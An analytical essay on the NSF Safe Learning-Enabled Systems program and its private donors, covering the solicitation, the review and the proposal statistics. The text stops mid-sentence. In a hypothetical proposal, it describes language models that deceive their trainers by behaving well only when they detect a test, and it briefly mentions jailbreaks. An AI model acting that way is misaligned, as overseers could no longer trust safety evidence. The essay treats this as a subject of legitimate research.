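# The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program as a test of funding AI safety research through a science agency

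## The program, the agency and the donors

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) was a $20 million research program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It took applications in 2023 and 2024 and paid researchers, mostly at universities, to work on the safety of learning-enabled systems, which are systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving cars or chatbots. Part of the money came from two private organizations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which wanted more research on AI safety and already funded a good deal of it themselves.

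NSF is the US government's main agency for basic research and science education. It funds proposals from scientists, engineers and educators across the country, according to *Super Intelligence*, a current NSF page on its AI funding. Three divisions of the agency's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) shared SLES. Michael Littman headed one of them while on leave from a professorship at Brown University, as he described in FedScoop's *Q&A*. NSF relies on many such temporary staff, known as rotators.

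Federal News Network compared the program's aim to the safety that engineers expect of bridges and airplanes. Littman said software that learns poses an extra difficulty because it must stay safe while it keeps changing as new data comes in.

### How NSF handles a proposal

A competition starts with a solicitation, the public document in which NSF announces the funding and sets the scope, rules and criteria. NSF promises applicants at least 90 days between the announcement and the deadline. The principal investigator (PI), the researcher who will lead the project, writes the proposal, but the university submits it and receives any grant.

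NSF staff then check that the proposal is complete and follows the rules, and they can return one that fails this check without review. The rest go to a program officer (also called a program director), a scientist on NSF's staff who picks outside experts to review each proposal, usually three to ten under NSF's 2023 rules. Some of these experts sit on a review panel, which reads a batch of proposals and discusses them together. Others write an opinion without joining a panel, which NSF calls an ad hoc review. Applicants may suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer does not have to follow these requests.

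All reviewers apply the same two criteria: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). A solicitation can add its own criteria, as the SLES solicitation did.

In NSF's process, called merit review, the reviewers only advise. NSF warns applicants that unanimous "excellent" ratings do not guarantee funding and that a proposal can be funded without them. The program officer also considers whether the portfolio as a whole contains different approaches to a problem, whether a risky idea could change a field, and whether a grant would build up a promising new area. A donor who gives money to NSF therefore relies heavily on a few program officers' judgment of what good safety research looks like. In SLES, the donors could observe the review, but NSF made the decisions.

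The program officer's recommendation goes to the division director, who normally gives the final approval on scientific grounds. NSF tries to reach this decision within six months of the deadline. Its Division of Grants and Agreements then reviews the business side of the proposal, which generally takes up to 30 days, or longer if NSF has to coordinate with a private funder. Only a grants officer in that division can commit the government's money, so encouragement from a program officer is not binding.

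Unsuccessful applicants receive the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, and an explanation of the decision. They may revise the proposal and resubmit it, and many do. PIs submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award they get. In a program with two deadlines, only teams rejected in the first round had another chance.

### Who the donors are

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff choose causes, investigate possible grants and recommend them, and Good Ventures provides the money.

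Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. The SLES documents use the older name. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

Coefficient Giving compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how little money they already attract) and their tractability (how far more money would help). It has funded AI safety since 2015. Its economic argument for doing so is that frontier companies collect the rewards of more capable AI immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. Competition therefore pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and philanthropy can make up some of the difference.

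SLES-funded researchers have made much the same argument for government money. They met with other specialists at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The resulting *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) says that industry gives safety a lower priority because it is hard to turn into profit, so it is a good subject for publicly funded academic research. The premise is plausible, but it supports funding through a foundation that makes its own grants just as well as funding through an agency.

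The partners may also have had somewhat different dangers in mind. Open Philanthropy filed its SLES grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the heading it uses for harm from AI systems much more capable than today's. Much of the work it supports there is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Alur and colleagues trace the program to a more immediate need for safe autonomous systems in control and robotics, though they wrote as researchers in the field two years after the launch, and theirs is not NSF's official account of its motives. Still, keeping a robot from hitting a wall takes rather different research from keeping a language model from deceiving its users, and one solicitation had to cover both.

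### From negotiation to archive

Some people in AI safety saw NSF as a possible funder before SLES existed. In January 2022, Murphy (2022), in *Action*, asked readers of an online forum to help persuade the agency to include AI safety in its Convergence Accelerator, a separate program that was then choosing its topics for 2023. Supporters of NSF funding within the field thought that grants would mark AI safety as a legitimate academic subject, which might matter more than the money. Skeptics expected the money to go to established academics who would relabel their existing work as "safety", and some feared that universities would settle too early on the wrong way of framing the problem.

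According to what AI safety researchers were told when SLES opened, the program came about separately, after a year of negotiation. If that is right, the talks began in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release that November, so the program was not a reaction to the chatbot boom.

NSF posted the solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023), on February 27, 2023. The agency offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years and expected to make about nine awards a year. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000, and Synergy projects $800,001 to $1.5 million. The first deadline was May 26, 88 days after the posting and two days short of the usual minimum. NSF held a webinar for applicants on April 5 (NSF, 2023).

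The donors' grant also dates from April 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million to NSF, which was to "regrant the funds" to research projects. The solicitation already named both donors by then, so the parties had evidently agreed on the partnership before the grant's formal date. The $5 million is a quarter of the announced total, so if it was the donors' whole contribution, NSF put in three dollars for each of theirs. The donors' actual leverage depends on what NSF would otherwise have done with its $15 million. If the agency had planned to spend that money on similar research anyway, the donors' $5 million paid for at most $5 million of new work.

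NSF (2023) announced the first awards on October 31, 2023, a little over five months after the deadline and within the six-month target. It awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more money and projects than it had planned for the year. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said in the announcement that through the program NSF was telling AI researchers that it considered safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI".

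The second and last deadline was January 16, 2024, eleven weeks after that announcement. HigherGov's copy of the federal grant listing, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gives an archive date of February 15, 2024, exactly 30 days after that deadline. The archiving looks routine rather than a judgment on the program. In 2025, Alur and colleagues still referred to the "first two iterations" of the call, as if more might come, but NSF now marks its own page for the program, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, as archived.

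NSF is still involved in AI safety. In 2026 it set up *AI Forge* with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to speed up research on how AI models work internally, how to keep control of them, and how to make them withstand attack. The program's stated purpose is national security, and NSF planned for a nonprofit to run its central forum from that summer.

### Two ways to spend a safety budget

A donor who wants more AI safety research can choose projects and fund them directly. In April 2022, a year before its NSF grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $14.46 million for a group of alignment projects, listed under *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. That is nearly three times what it gave NSF. Direct grants let the donor control every choice, but its own staff have to find the researchers and judge their plans, and a small staff can evaluate only so many.

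The other way is to pay an agency that already has reviewers, program officers and standing with universities. An NSF call for proposals reaches professors who have never heard of Open Philanthropy, and an NSF grant helps a career in a way that a foundation's grant may not. However, a donor who funds research this way gives up control over the grants.

Open Philanthropy had paid other funders to make grants before. Its 2022 Regranting Challenge awarded $150 million to organizations such as the Gates Foundation for use in areas where, according to Coefficient Giving, they had greater expertise. That reasoning is weaker for NSF. The agency certainly knows more than the donors about running a grant competition in computer science, but it is much less clear that it and its reviewers knew more about alignment in 2023.

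Five things would show whether the NSF route works and whether it can grow:

1. The fit of the solicitation. If its scope left out the research that the donors cared about, or described it so loosely that applicants could send in whatever they were already doing, good administration afterwards would not help.
2. The number and quality of the proposals. More money buys more good research only if good proposals are going unfunded, or if a bigger budget would draw in new ones.
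3. The supply of reviewers. At three to ten reviewers each, a hundred proposals take between 300 and 1,000 reviews, from people who know the subject and have no stake in the outcome.
4. Staff time. Program officers have to recruit those reviewers, weigh what they write and then look after the grants for years, and NSF has lost staff since 2025.
5. The research that results. It has to be useful for safety, and some of it has to be additional, meaning that it would not have existed without the donors' money.

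Skeptics in 2022 worried about the first and last of these. A program could attract plenty of strong proposals, review them fairly and on time, and still prove the skeptics right by funding respectable work that researchers would have done under another label. The middle three matter more for expanding a program. An agency can usually find reviewers and staff hours for one small program by borrowing them from its other work, but this gets harder as the program grows.

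SLES is a single case without a control group. NSF did not choose winners at random among the good proposals, so the losing teams are not a fair comparison for the winners. Nobody gave the donors' own grantmakers a matching $20 million to see what they would have funded. Both rounds ran under the same solicitation, so comparing them does not show how different rules would have worked. ChatGPT appeared a few months before the call opened, and academic interest in AI safety would probably have grown after that even without SLES, so a rise in safety papers since 2023 is weak evidence that the program worked. Other funders' calls and NSF's own earlier bursts of spending offer some comparison, but they differ from SLES in size, subject and year.

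## What the solicitation asked for and what the donors could see and decide

The wording of the solicitation determined what researchers could propose and what reviewers had to look for. The donors had no vote on the awards, so the drafting of the solicitation was probably their best chance to shape the program. NSF said the program built on the joint goals of all three organizations but did not say who contributed which part.

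### What counted as safety

Developers usually test a machine-learning system on a fixed set of examples held out of its training. NSF considered this too weak for high-stakes uses such as medicine or driving, where a system will eventually meet conditions that the examples do not cover. It also conceded that nobody may be able to prove a learned component safe for every possible input. As a compromise, it let researchers generate test data systematically from conditions that were realistic but harsher than usual. For a self-driving car, that might mean more glare, heavy rain and pedestrians stepping off the curb than in an ordinary week of driving.

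The guarantee had to be "end-to-end", covering the whole system. A vision network that spots 99.9% of pedestrians does not make a car safe if the brakes respond too late. Researchers had to state the guarantee precisely and support it with analysis, which they could back with experiments, mathematical proof or both. NSF also wanted better ways to monitor deployed systems for odd behavior, to catch dangers nobody had foreseen, which it called "unknown unknowns". It said researchers might in some cases need to reverse-engineer a model and inspect its internal logic to find problems they would miss by looking only at inputs and outputs.

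The donors' concerns are easiest to recognize in NSF's list of what can go wrong. Besides crashes and prediction errors, NSF listed silent failures, such as a system reporting unjustified confidence about unfamiliar inputs or "competently achieving unintended objectives". The quoted phrase fairly summarizes what alignment researchers worry about, and NSF repeated it in the notice for its April 2023 webinar. The agency also accepted research on foundational systems that other developers adapt to many uses. That covers large language models, although NSF never named them in the solicitation.

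Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from engineering. The kinds of safety NSF listed included robustness, resilience to rare disasters and reliability when humans make mistakes. The techniques it listed included program analysis, simulation and verification (proving that software meets a specification). The program description mentions neither alignment nor deception.

Five months later, NSF was willing to use the word "alignment" in *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for much larger research centers at $16 million to $20 million each. Applicants under its "Strengthening AI" theme had to work on alignment and show how they would measure whether a system's behavior matched human intentions. SLES applicants could propose the same kind of work but did not have to.

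NSF's public explanations of SLES also focused on present-day systems. Federal News Network gave the example of face recognition, where 120 faces with varied skin tones make better training data than 10,000 white faces. Littman told the outlet that systems trained on biased data take shortcuts. Such failures harm people, but they differ from the dangers that led Open Philanthropy to make its grant.

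NSF defined success for the program as a whole: developers of future systems should be able to explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Better drones and medical devices could meet that standard without anyone learning much about the dangers of highly capable AI.

### Four required sections

Each proposal had a project description of up to 15 pages. In it, NSF required four sections under fixed headings:

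- Components: the learning parts of the system, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: a plain-language account of the safety plan, which could rest on mathematics or on experiments, and of why the safety properties are critical to the system.
- Safety Plan: the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and an automated or partly automated technique for establishing how far it has the promised properties.
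- Validation: a plan for checking the technique through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems, which could be small-scale versions.

NSF returned a proposal without review if any of the four headings was missing. It also returned proposals for the larger Synergy awards if they did not promise experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Reviewers then used the four headings as criteria alongside intellectual merit and broader impacts.

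These rules partly address the skeptics' concern that academics would relabel their existing work. A researcher could not just add the word "safety" to a proposal about faster training, because applicants had to name a safety property, say when it would hold and explain how to test it. However, a researcher who already verified robot controllers could meet every requirement without changing the direction of their work or relabeling it.

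The criteria also left out the scale of the possible harm and whether the results would still apply to much more capable systems, both of which the donors presumably cared about. Applicants did have to explain why safety was critical to their own system. NSF came closest to addressing these concerns when it asked for general methods that go beyond particular problems, work on state-of-the-art systems and can scale up. Depending on whether they shared the donors' outlook, reviewers could have read that request as a reason to favor alignment research or as a call for faster verification software.

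### What NSF ruled out

NSF excluded projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness or rare extreme events. It also excluded work on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on their safety. The two exclusions overlap, and both mostly restate the program's purpose.

The exclusion of security had more effect. It ruled out research on protecting learning-enabled systems from adversaries. NSF gave no reason, but it may have wanted to avoid overlap with its existing Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program. In its earlier call on fairness in AI, NSF had told applicants that certain privacy projects belonged in that program.

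The line between what NSF would fund and what it excluded is hard to draw because researchers use the same techniques on both sides. NSF wanted systems tested under pessimistic conditions, and searching for the images most likely to fool a vision system is a good way to do that. Defending the system against a hacker who plants such images was out of scope. For chatbots, the exclusion probably ruled out much of the work on jailbreaks, the prompts that users write to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Three years later, NSF and DARPA instead made adversarial robustness one of the three main research areas of AI Forge, according to Griffin (2026).

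NSF's remaining exclusion ruled out proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Some people in AI safety fear that research done in the name of safety will make AI systems more capable and bring the dangers closer. When AI safety researchers discussed the solicitation online in 2023, one welcomed the exclusion as a ban on work with large side effects of that kind. Another thought it excluded only projects that make a system safer by making it less incompetent. That researcher argued that a project could still improve a model's awareness of its own situation, or produce tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for building stronger ones.

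The second reader was right about the text. NSF's rule concerns how a project makes a system safer, and a project can satisfy it regardless of what else its results make possible. Elsewhere in the solicitation, the agency invited methods for improving performance by adapting a model's internal logic. It did not tell reviewers to weigh a project's effect on capabilities. The exclusion did block the easiest form of relabeling, in which a team argues that its classifier is more accurate and therefore safer. A donor who wanted safety research to advance faster than capabilities would have needed the solicitation to include a further requirement.

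### How three imaginary proposals would fare

Suppose a team wants to build a drone that uses neural networks to fly and inspect bridges. Under Components, the team describes the network that interprets the camera images and the one that steers. In the Rationale, it promises that the drone will never come within two meters of a person while the team's assumptions hold, and explains why a collision could be fatal. The Safety Plan states those assumptions, such as wind below 12 meters per second and a known limit on the camera's errors. It also describes software that calculates every position the drone could reach in the next few seconds and checks that none is too close to a person. If the wind exceeds the limit, a monitor hands control to a simpler program. For Validation, the team runs simulations and then flies a small drone in a netted hall. Hardly anything in the solicitation would force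 this team to change its plans, and the test flights would satisfy the extra rule for a Synergy award.

An interpretability team that wants to study how a language model represents doubt would have to do more work on its application. NSF named the inspection of internal logic as a possible route to safety, so the topic is welcome, but the Rationale has to include a safety property, and understanding a model is not one. The team could promise a detector that uses the model's internal activity to catch 95% of the firmly worded medical answers that the model gives despite internal signs of doubt. That would be a sensible project, and the target might even improve it, but the team would be committing itself to a result before knowing whether the model represents doubt in any form that researchers can find. A more exploratory plan to map what the parts of the network do would be harder to fit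 under the four headings.

A team studying whether language models deceive their trainers would have to explain more than other applicants about how its project fit the solicitation. The subject falls under NSF's phrase about unintended objectives. The team could also name a property to test, such as whether the model behaves the same when it detects that it is being tested as when it doesn't. For Validation, the team could deliberately train small models to deceive and check whether its method catches them.

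NSF wanted evidence from test conditions that resemble real ones, but that evidence is worth little if a model can tell the two apart and behaves well only during tests. The team would be investigating whether anyone can trust the evidence NSF required, so it could hardly offer a firm guarantee of its own. It might find that models do deceive their trainers, which would be important to know, but a strict reviewer could object that the project had not made any system safer. Another reviewer might call the project security research because it treats the model as a possible opponent. NSF almost certainly meant human attackers by "adversaries", but the solicitation does not define the term.

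All three projects could have won an award under this text. The drone team could submit roughly what it would have written anyway, but the deception team would need a sympathetic reading from reviewers and from the program officers who chose those reviewers. NSF listed four program directors for SLES. Only one worked in Littman's division, and the other three came from the divisions for computing foundations and computer networks. Littman told Federal News Network that his division houses Robust Intelligence, a core program that deals with the strengths and limits of AI's basic algorithms. Applicants unsure whether their idea fitted could contact the four program directors, attend the webinar or read the frequently asked questions, which appear in Granted AI's copy of the program page.

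### Who could apply, and for how much

NSF accepted proposals from accredited US colleges and universities, and from US nonprofits directly associated with research or education, such as independent research laboratories and professional societies. An independent nonprofit that studies alignment might have qualified. AI companies and foreign universities could not submit proposals. Company researchers could still join a university's team, which mattered for language-model research because companies had the strongest models. The solicitation's sample list of project personnel includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation.

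Each person could take part in only one proposal per deadline, whether as PI, co-PI, senior researcher or consultant. Nobody could hold a leading or senior role on more than two awards over the life of the program. (NSF's explanation of the one-proposal limit was confusing because it also said NSF would accept the first two proposals from anyone who exceeded it.) The limit kept well-known researchers from joining many proposals at once and presumably reduced the number NSF had to review. It also made specialists harder to recruit in a field that had few of them. If five robotics groups wanted the same alignment researcher as a consultant, only one could include that person in its proposal.

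Universities and laboratories had no such limit. Researchers at the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on proposals for both award sizes. According to Mallon, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas developed a Foundation proposal, and Dinesh Jayaraman contributed to a Synergy proposal. A large department with many eligible professors could submit more proposals than a small nonprofit with two senior researchers, which could submit at most two per deadline, one led by each.

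NSF did not require letters of intent or preliminary proposals. This helped newcomers, because a team could decide late to apply, but it left NSF with no early count of proposals and no formal stage for discouraging ideas that did not fit. For the AI Institutes, NSF required a short preliminary proposal and told each team whether it encouraged a full one. A similar step might have saved some SLES applicants from writing 15 pages on the wrong subject, but it would also have added another round of work for program officers.

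The numbers in the solicitation suggest that NSF planned the budget around projects of the maximum size. It expected to make up to five Foundation awards and up to four Synergy awards at each deadline:

5 × $800,000 + 4 × $1,500,000 = $4 million + $6 million = $10 million

That is exactly the amount the agency had announced for each year.

Foundation projects could last up to three years and Synergy projects up to four. At the maximum budget and length, a Foundation project received about $267,000 a year and a Synergy project about $375,000. These sums had to cover the university's overhead and travel to an annual meeting of the program's PIs. That is enough for a professor and a few students to do a good deal of theory, verification or work on small models, but not to train a model anywhere near the size of the leading companies' systems. A team that wanted to study those systems would have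 needed access from a company, or would have had to use openly released models instead.

### What the donors could see

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures observed the review and could see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, according to NSF. After the awards, NSF would share information from the annual and final project reports with them. The donors' employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

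Under the published rules, Open Philanthropy's staff only observed the evaluation of proposals, though some people in AI safety thought the donors had a larger role. In a later online discussion of the funded projects, one commenter argued that most of them must be relevant to advanced AI because Open Philanthropy's staff had helped evaluate them. The staff's presence may still have had some influence, since program officers knew that an unhappy donor was unlikely to pay for another round. But an award did not mean that Open Philanthropy approved of the project.

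The access was useful in itself, because a foundation that reads every proposal, including the unsuccessful ones, learns which professors want to work on safety and what independent reviewers think of their plans. It would be even more useful if the foundation could directly fund a promising team that NSF had turned down. The solicitation neither provides for this nor forbids it.

The ban on employees did not cover researchers whom Open Philanthropy already funded, and in a small field some of them were bound to be potential applicants. Excluding them would have removed many of the people who knew the subject best. NSF relied on its ordinary rules to keep reviewers from evaluating proposals where they had a conflict of interest.

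### How NSF treated other private partners

Amazon began funding research on fairness in AI with NSF four years before SLES. Henry Kautz, then the NSF division director in charge, said in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) that each side planned to provide about $10 million over three years. Amazon had much less access to the selection than the SLES donors. In the 2021 solicitation, NSF barred the company from observing the review or receiving any proposals. Amazon learned only the number of proposals, the number of organizations that applied, the number of proposals in each rating category, and the names and budget figures it needed to pay the winners.

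After the selection, though, Amazon had more power than the SLES donors. It paid its share directly to the researchers through a separate contract or gift, whereas Open Philanthropy's money went through NSF. Amazon could also require its own reports, meetings and site visits, and it received a free license to inventions from the research. It did not receive NSF's own project reports. The public record understates the size of these projects because, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* points out, the budgets cover only the government's share.

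For its 2023 call for AI Institutes, NSF took unrestricted donations from two companies, the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel. The companies could not observe the review, but afterward NSF could show them the proposals still in contention for the theme they supported, along with the reviews, and consider their comments before deciding. Applicants under the "Strengthening AI" theme could file a one-sentence objection to funding from a particular partner. SLES applicants had no such option, so a professor who did not want to be associated with Open Philanthropy could only choose not to apply. NSF later announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub in partnership with the two companies.

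The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, had the strongest position in the same call. It agreed to pay half the cost of up to two institutes for AI in astronomy, up to $20 million in all. Its program directors could sit in on the panels and read the reviews. They then discussed the results with their NSF counterparts until they reached agreement, and both sides recommended the winners together.

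| Program and partner | Observes the review? | Sees proposals? | Say in the awards | After the awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES: Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Yes | Yes, with unsigned reviews | None | Receive information from project reports |
| Fairness in AI: Amazon | No | No | None | Pays researchers directly, can require reports, gets a license to inventions |
| AI Institutes: Capital One and Intel | No | Finalists, if NSF chooses | Can comment before NSF decides | Receive project reports, can offer software and staff, get a license to inventions |
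| AI Institutes: Simons Foundation | Yes | Yes, with unsigned reviews | Recommends winners jointly with NSF | Pays half through its own award |

The Simons terms show that NSF could give a foundation a real part in choosing projects. Differences between the programs may explain why the SLES donors did not get one. Simons paid half and managed its own grants, while Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the SLES budget. Scientists also disagree less about the value of astronomy than about the dangers of advanced AI. It is unknown whether the SLES donors asked for a larger role or preferred not to have one.

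### For and against keeping the donors at a distance

Universities respect NSF awards partly because a public agency chooses the projects on the advice of independent experts. If Open Philanthropy had picked the winners, the awards would have been closer to ordinary foundation grants with NSF's name on them, and the donors would have lost part of what they were paying for.

Keeping donors out of award decisions also protects public money. Most of the $20 million apparently came from taxpayers, who had not agreed to let a private foundation with strong views on AI decide how to spend it. Open Philanthropy already supported many people in the field, so a vote on awards would have had its staff judging their own grantees and those grantees' competitors.

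AIwire (2019) reported that excluding Amazon from the selection had done little to reassure skeptics, who feared that large technology companies were gaining too much influence over the guidelines for fair AI. They were worried about the choice of subject, which a partner can influence even when it is kept out of the review. The SLES donors had a similar opportunity to influence the subject before the review began, but they had less to gain commercially because they had no products to sell and NSF gave them no license to the results.

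The main disadvantage of keeping donors at a distance is that they cannot correct the program if it departs from their aims. If the first awards had gone almost entirely to drones and robots, the donors could have complained or refused to pay for a further program, but they could not have redirected the second round. Both rounds used the same solicitation, and the eleven weeks between the first awards and the second deadline were too short to give applicants the usual notice of a revised one. As observers, the donors would have known sooner what kind of work the first round was favoring, but only NSF could have acted on that information.

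The fairness program had a simple way around this problem. NSF issued a revised solicitation for the 2021 round and used it to change the permitted project budgets. Writing a new solicitation for each round lets both partners review the previous awards and adjust the scope, but it does not prevent a program from broadening. Kautz told Nextgov that the fairness awards had expanded to include language processing, computer vision and criminal justice. He regarded this as progress, though a donor with a narrower aim might have seen it as drift.

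The SLES donors could have reduced the risk by insisting on a narrower solicitation. During the earlier effort to interest NSF in AI safety, one supporter suggested asking the agency to fund only research on the internal workings of neural networks. That restriction would have excluded the drone research, and also the deception study unless its team worked on the model's internals. But it would have tied the program to one approach that might fail. With fewer eligible researchers, NSF would also have had fewer proposals to choose from and fewer qualified people to review them.

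A smaller change might have been enough. SLES already had four review criteria of its own, and NSF could have added a fifth on whether a project's results would still matter for systems much more capable than today's. Every reviewer would then have had to consider the donors' main concern, and NSF would still have chosen the projects. Drone teams could still have applied, but they would have had to explain how their methods would be useful beyond drones.

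## How many proposals came in and how good they were

NSF does not appear to have published the number of SLES proposals for either deadline. Its announcement of the first 11 projects did not include the number, and Littman did not give it in his public remarks about the program. NSF publishes proposal counts and funding rates (the share of reviewed proposals that receive an award) for each fiscal year, but the count for a program this small can't be worked out from agency-wide totals. The number may be in the reports of Committees of Visitors, the outside experts who periodically review how NSF's divisions handle proposals. Open Philanthropy probably knows it, since its staff could see the proposals.

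### Estimating the count

The number of awards gives a rough estimate of how many projects competed. If NSF funded 20% of them, for instance, 11 awards would mean about 55 projects. Actual CISE funding rates are a better guide. According to Granted AI's *AI Grant Success Rates by Agency*, CISE funded 22% of the proposals it reviewed in fiscal 2024. Littman's division, which houses the core AI programs, funded 317 of 2,122, or 14.9%.

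| Assumed funding rate | Competing projects | Projects turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 26 |
| 22% (CISE, 2024) | 50 | 39 |
| 20% | 55 | 44 |
| 14.9% (Littman's division, 2024) | 74 | 63 |
| 10% | 110 | 99 |

The two CISE funding rates suggest that 50 to 74 projects competed in the first round. Those rates are from 2024, and NSF paid for the round from its 2023 budget, but the agency's overall funding rate seems to have changed little between the two years.

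SLES may not have been a typical CISE program, though. Its awards were fairly large and it opened three months after ChatGPT's release, which should have attracted applicants and pushed the funding rate down. But the narrow subject, the work of writing four required sections, and NSF's limit of one proposal per researcher per deadline would have kept people away. With three senior researchers on each team, 110 projects would have needed 330 different people. The US probably had that many researchers in the field if it includes robotics and software verification, but all of them would have had to decide to apply within 88 days. NSF seems most likely to have received between 40 and 80 projects, though no public information rules out a number outside that range.

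NSF planned about nine awards in the second round, which would imply 41 to 60 projects at the same two rates. Some of those were probably resubmissions of projects rejected in the first round, so adding the two rounds together would overstate how many different ideas NSF received.

### Why a project can count as several proposals

Universities can apply to NSF together in two ways. One can submit a single proposal and pay the others out of its grant, or each can submit a linked proposal and receive its own grant. NSF may count linked proposals separately, so a team of three universities can appear in the statistics as three proposals and, if it wins, three awards.

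This happened in SLES, where the University of Nebraska-Lincoln shared a first-round project with a research institute at Augusta University in Georgia. The page for Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* carries the label "Collaborative Research", which NSF uses for linked proposals. Six of the 11 winning projects involved more than one institution, and counting each institution once for every project it joined gives a total of 18. The first round therefore produced between 12 and 18 awards by NSF's count, depending on how the partners applied.

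If the losing teams had as many partners as the winners, 50 competing projects could have produced about 82 proposals. A count of 80 SLES proposals would then represent only about 50 teams.

Linked proposals can also change the funding rate. Suppose 50 projects competed, and the 39 that lost averaged only 1.3 institutions each, which makes about 51 losing proposals. NSF would have funded 11 of 50 projects (22%) but 18 of 69 proposals (26%). The CISE rates probably contain some of this distortion too, which is another reason to treat the estimates above as rough.

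### NSF's totals since 2023

| Fiscal year | Proposals | Awards | Funding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42,000 (forecast) | about 11,000 | about 26%, if the forecast was right |
| 2024 | about 40,000 | about 11,000 | about 27% |
| 2025 | 43,532 | 8,377 | 19% |
| 2026 | unknown | about 6,100 (August projection) | about 14%, if proposals stayed at the 2025 level |

The 2023 proposal figure is the least reliable because it is a forecast, which NSF made in March 2023 after receiving 38,700 proposals in fiscal 2022 (NSF, 2023). NSF also forecast 46,700 proposals for 2024, which proved far too high, so the 2023 forecast may have been too high as well. The 2023 award figure comes from a later NSF report. For 2024 and 2025, NSF reports give the number of proposals actually evaluated.

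NSF also uses a narrower count that leaves out some of its offices. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) uses this count to estimate 38,700 proposals and 7,400 awards for 2025. The funding rate is still 19%, but comparing the narrow count for one year with the broad count for another produces a false change in the number of proposals and awards.

The 2026 projection comes from *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on a Nature article. NSF had made 5,684 new awards by August 19, and the expected total of about 6,100 was 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024, mainly because $1 billion of the budget was in a central account that the core programs could not use. NSF had also begun paying for most grants in full upfront, which leaves less money for new ones in the short run. In late September, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026)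 reported that NSF was still making far fewer awards than usual.

The administration's 2027 budget request for NSF would fund 2,900 of 37,800 proposals, or 8%. Congress may well reject the request, as it did for 2026, when the administration asked for $3.9 billion and Congress provided $8.75 billion.

NSF's funding rate has dropped mainly because it is making fewer awards. Unless proposals have become much worse since 2024, NSF is now rejecting many that it would have funded then. Outside donors could fund some of them, but the totals cover every science and do not show how many of the rejected proposals concern AI safety.

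### Did proposals jump by 20% in 2025?

Reports that submissions to NSF rose by about 20% in fiscal 2025 look too high. NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals, up roughly 9% from about 40,000 the year before, and the number of reviews rose by 5%. Submissions could have grown faster than evaluations if more proposals were still waiting at the end of the year, but the published totals do not show a jump that large. There is support for a change of about a fifth in awards, which fell by 21% according to AIMBE (2026), a society of medical and biological engineers.

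AI-written proposals may have caused some of the increase, but nobody has shown how much. Researchers quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* say that several studies suggest a link between AI and the volume of applications is likely, but that it is impossible to pin down exactly. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* covers a study of about 5,700 confidential proposals to NSF and the National Institutes of Health, which found that AI use had risen sharply since 2023 and was associated with less original ideas. The study did not test whether AI leads people to apply more often. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff, attributed the agency's backlog to a 43-day government shutdown and a smaller workforce, and did not mention AI-written proposals.

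AI writing tools probably had little effect on the number of SLES proposals, at least in the first round, because ChatGPT was only six months old at the May 2023 deadline. They would have more effect on a new program. A polished 15-page proposal now takes much less work, so a large number of applications would be weaker evidence of interest in safety than it was in 2023.

### Three meanings of quality

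A donor could call the SLES proposals good because reviewers scored them highly, because NSF received more proposals worth funding than it could afford, or because the proposals addressed the dangers the donor cares about.

For the first of these, the only public evidence is Littman's remark to Federal News Network that NSF had received "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals". He was in a good position to know, and people who run a program do not always praise its applicants so warmly. But "some" could mean five or fifty, and "appear" suggests that the reviewers had not finished. He was also promoting a program that his own division helped to run.

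Even a full set of scores would not fully measure the proposals' quality as the donors saw it, because NSF's criteria left out some of what they cared about. AI also makes scores less informative by improving weak applicants' writing. The researchers in the first Times Higher Education article predict that if current trends continue, reviewers will face so many high-quality applications that their choices will become largely arbitrary.

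The number of fundable proposals that NSF turned down matters most for expansion. NSF panels sort proposals into groups, which Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)* lists as highly competitive, competitive, low competitive and not recommended. Proposals in the top two groups could reasonably be called fundable. NSF has not published how many SLES proposals in those groups were not funded.

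The size of the first round offers a hint. NSF made 11 awards for $10.9 million after planning about nine for $10 million. If every project received the maximum budget, the total fits only one mix:

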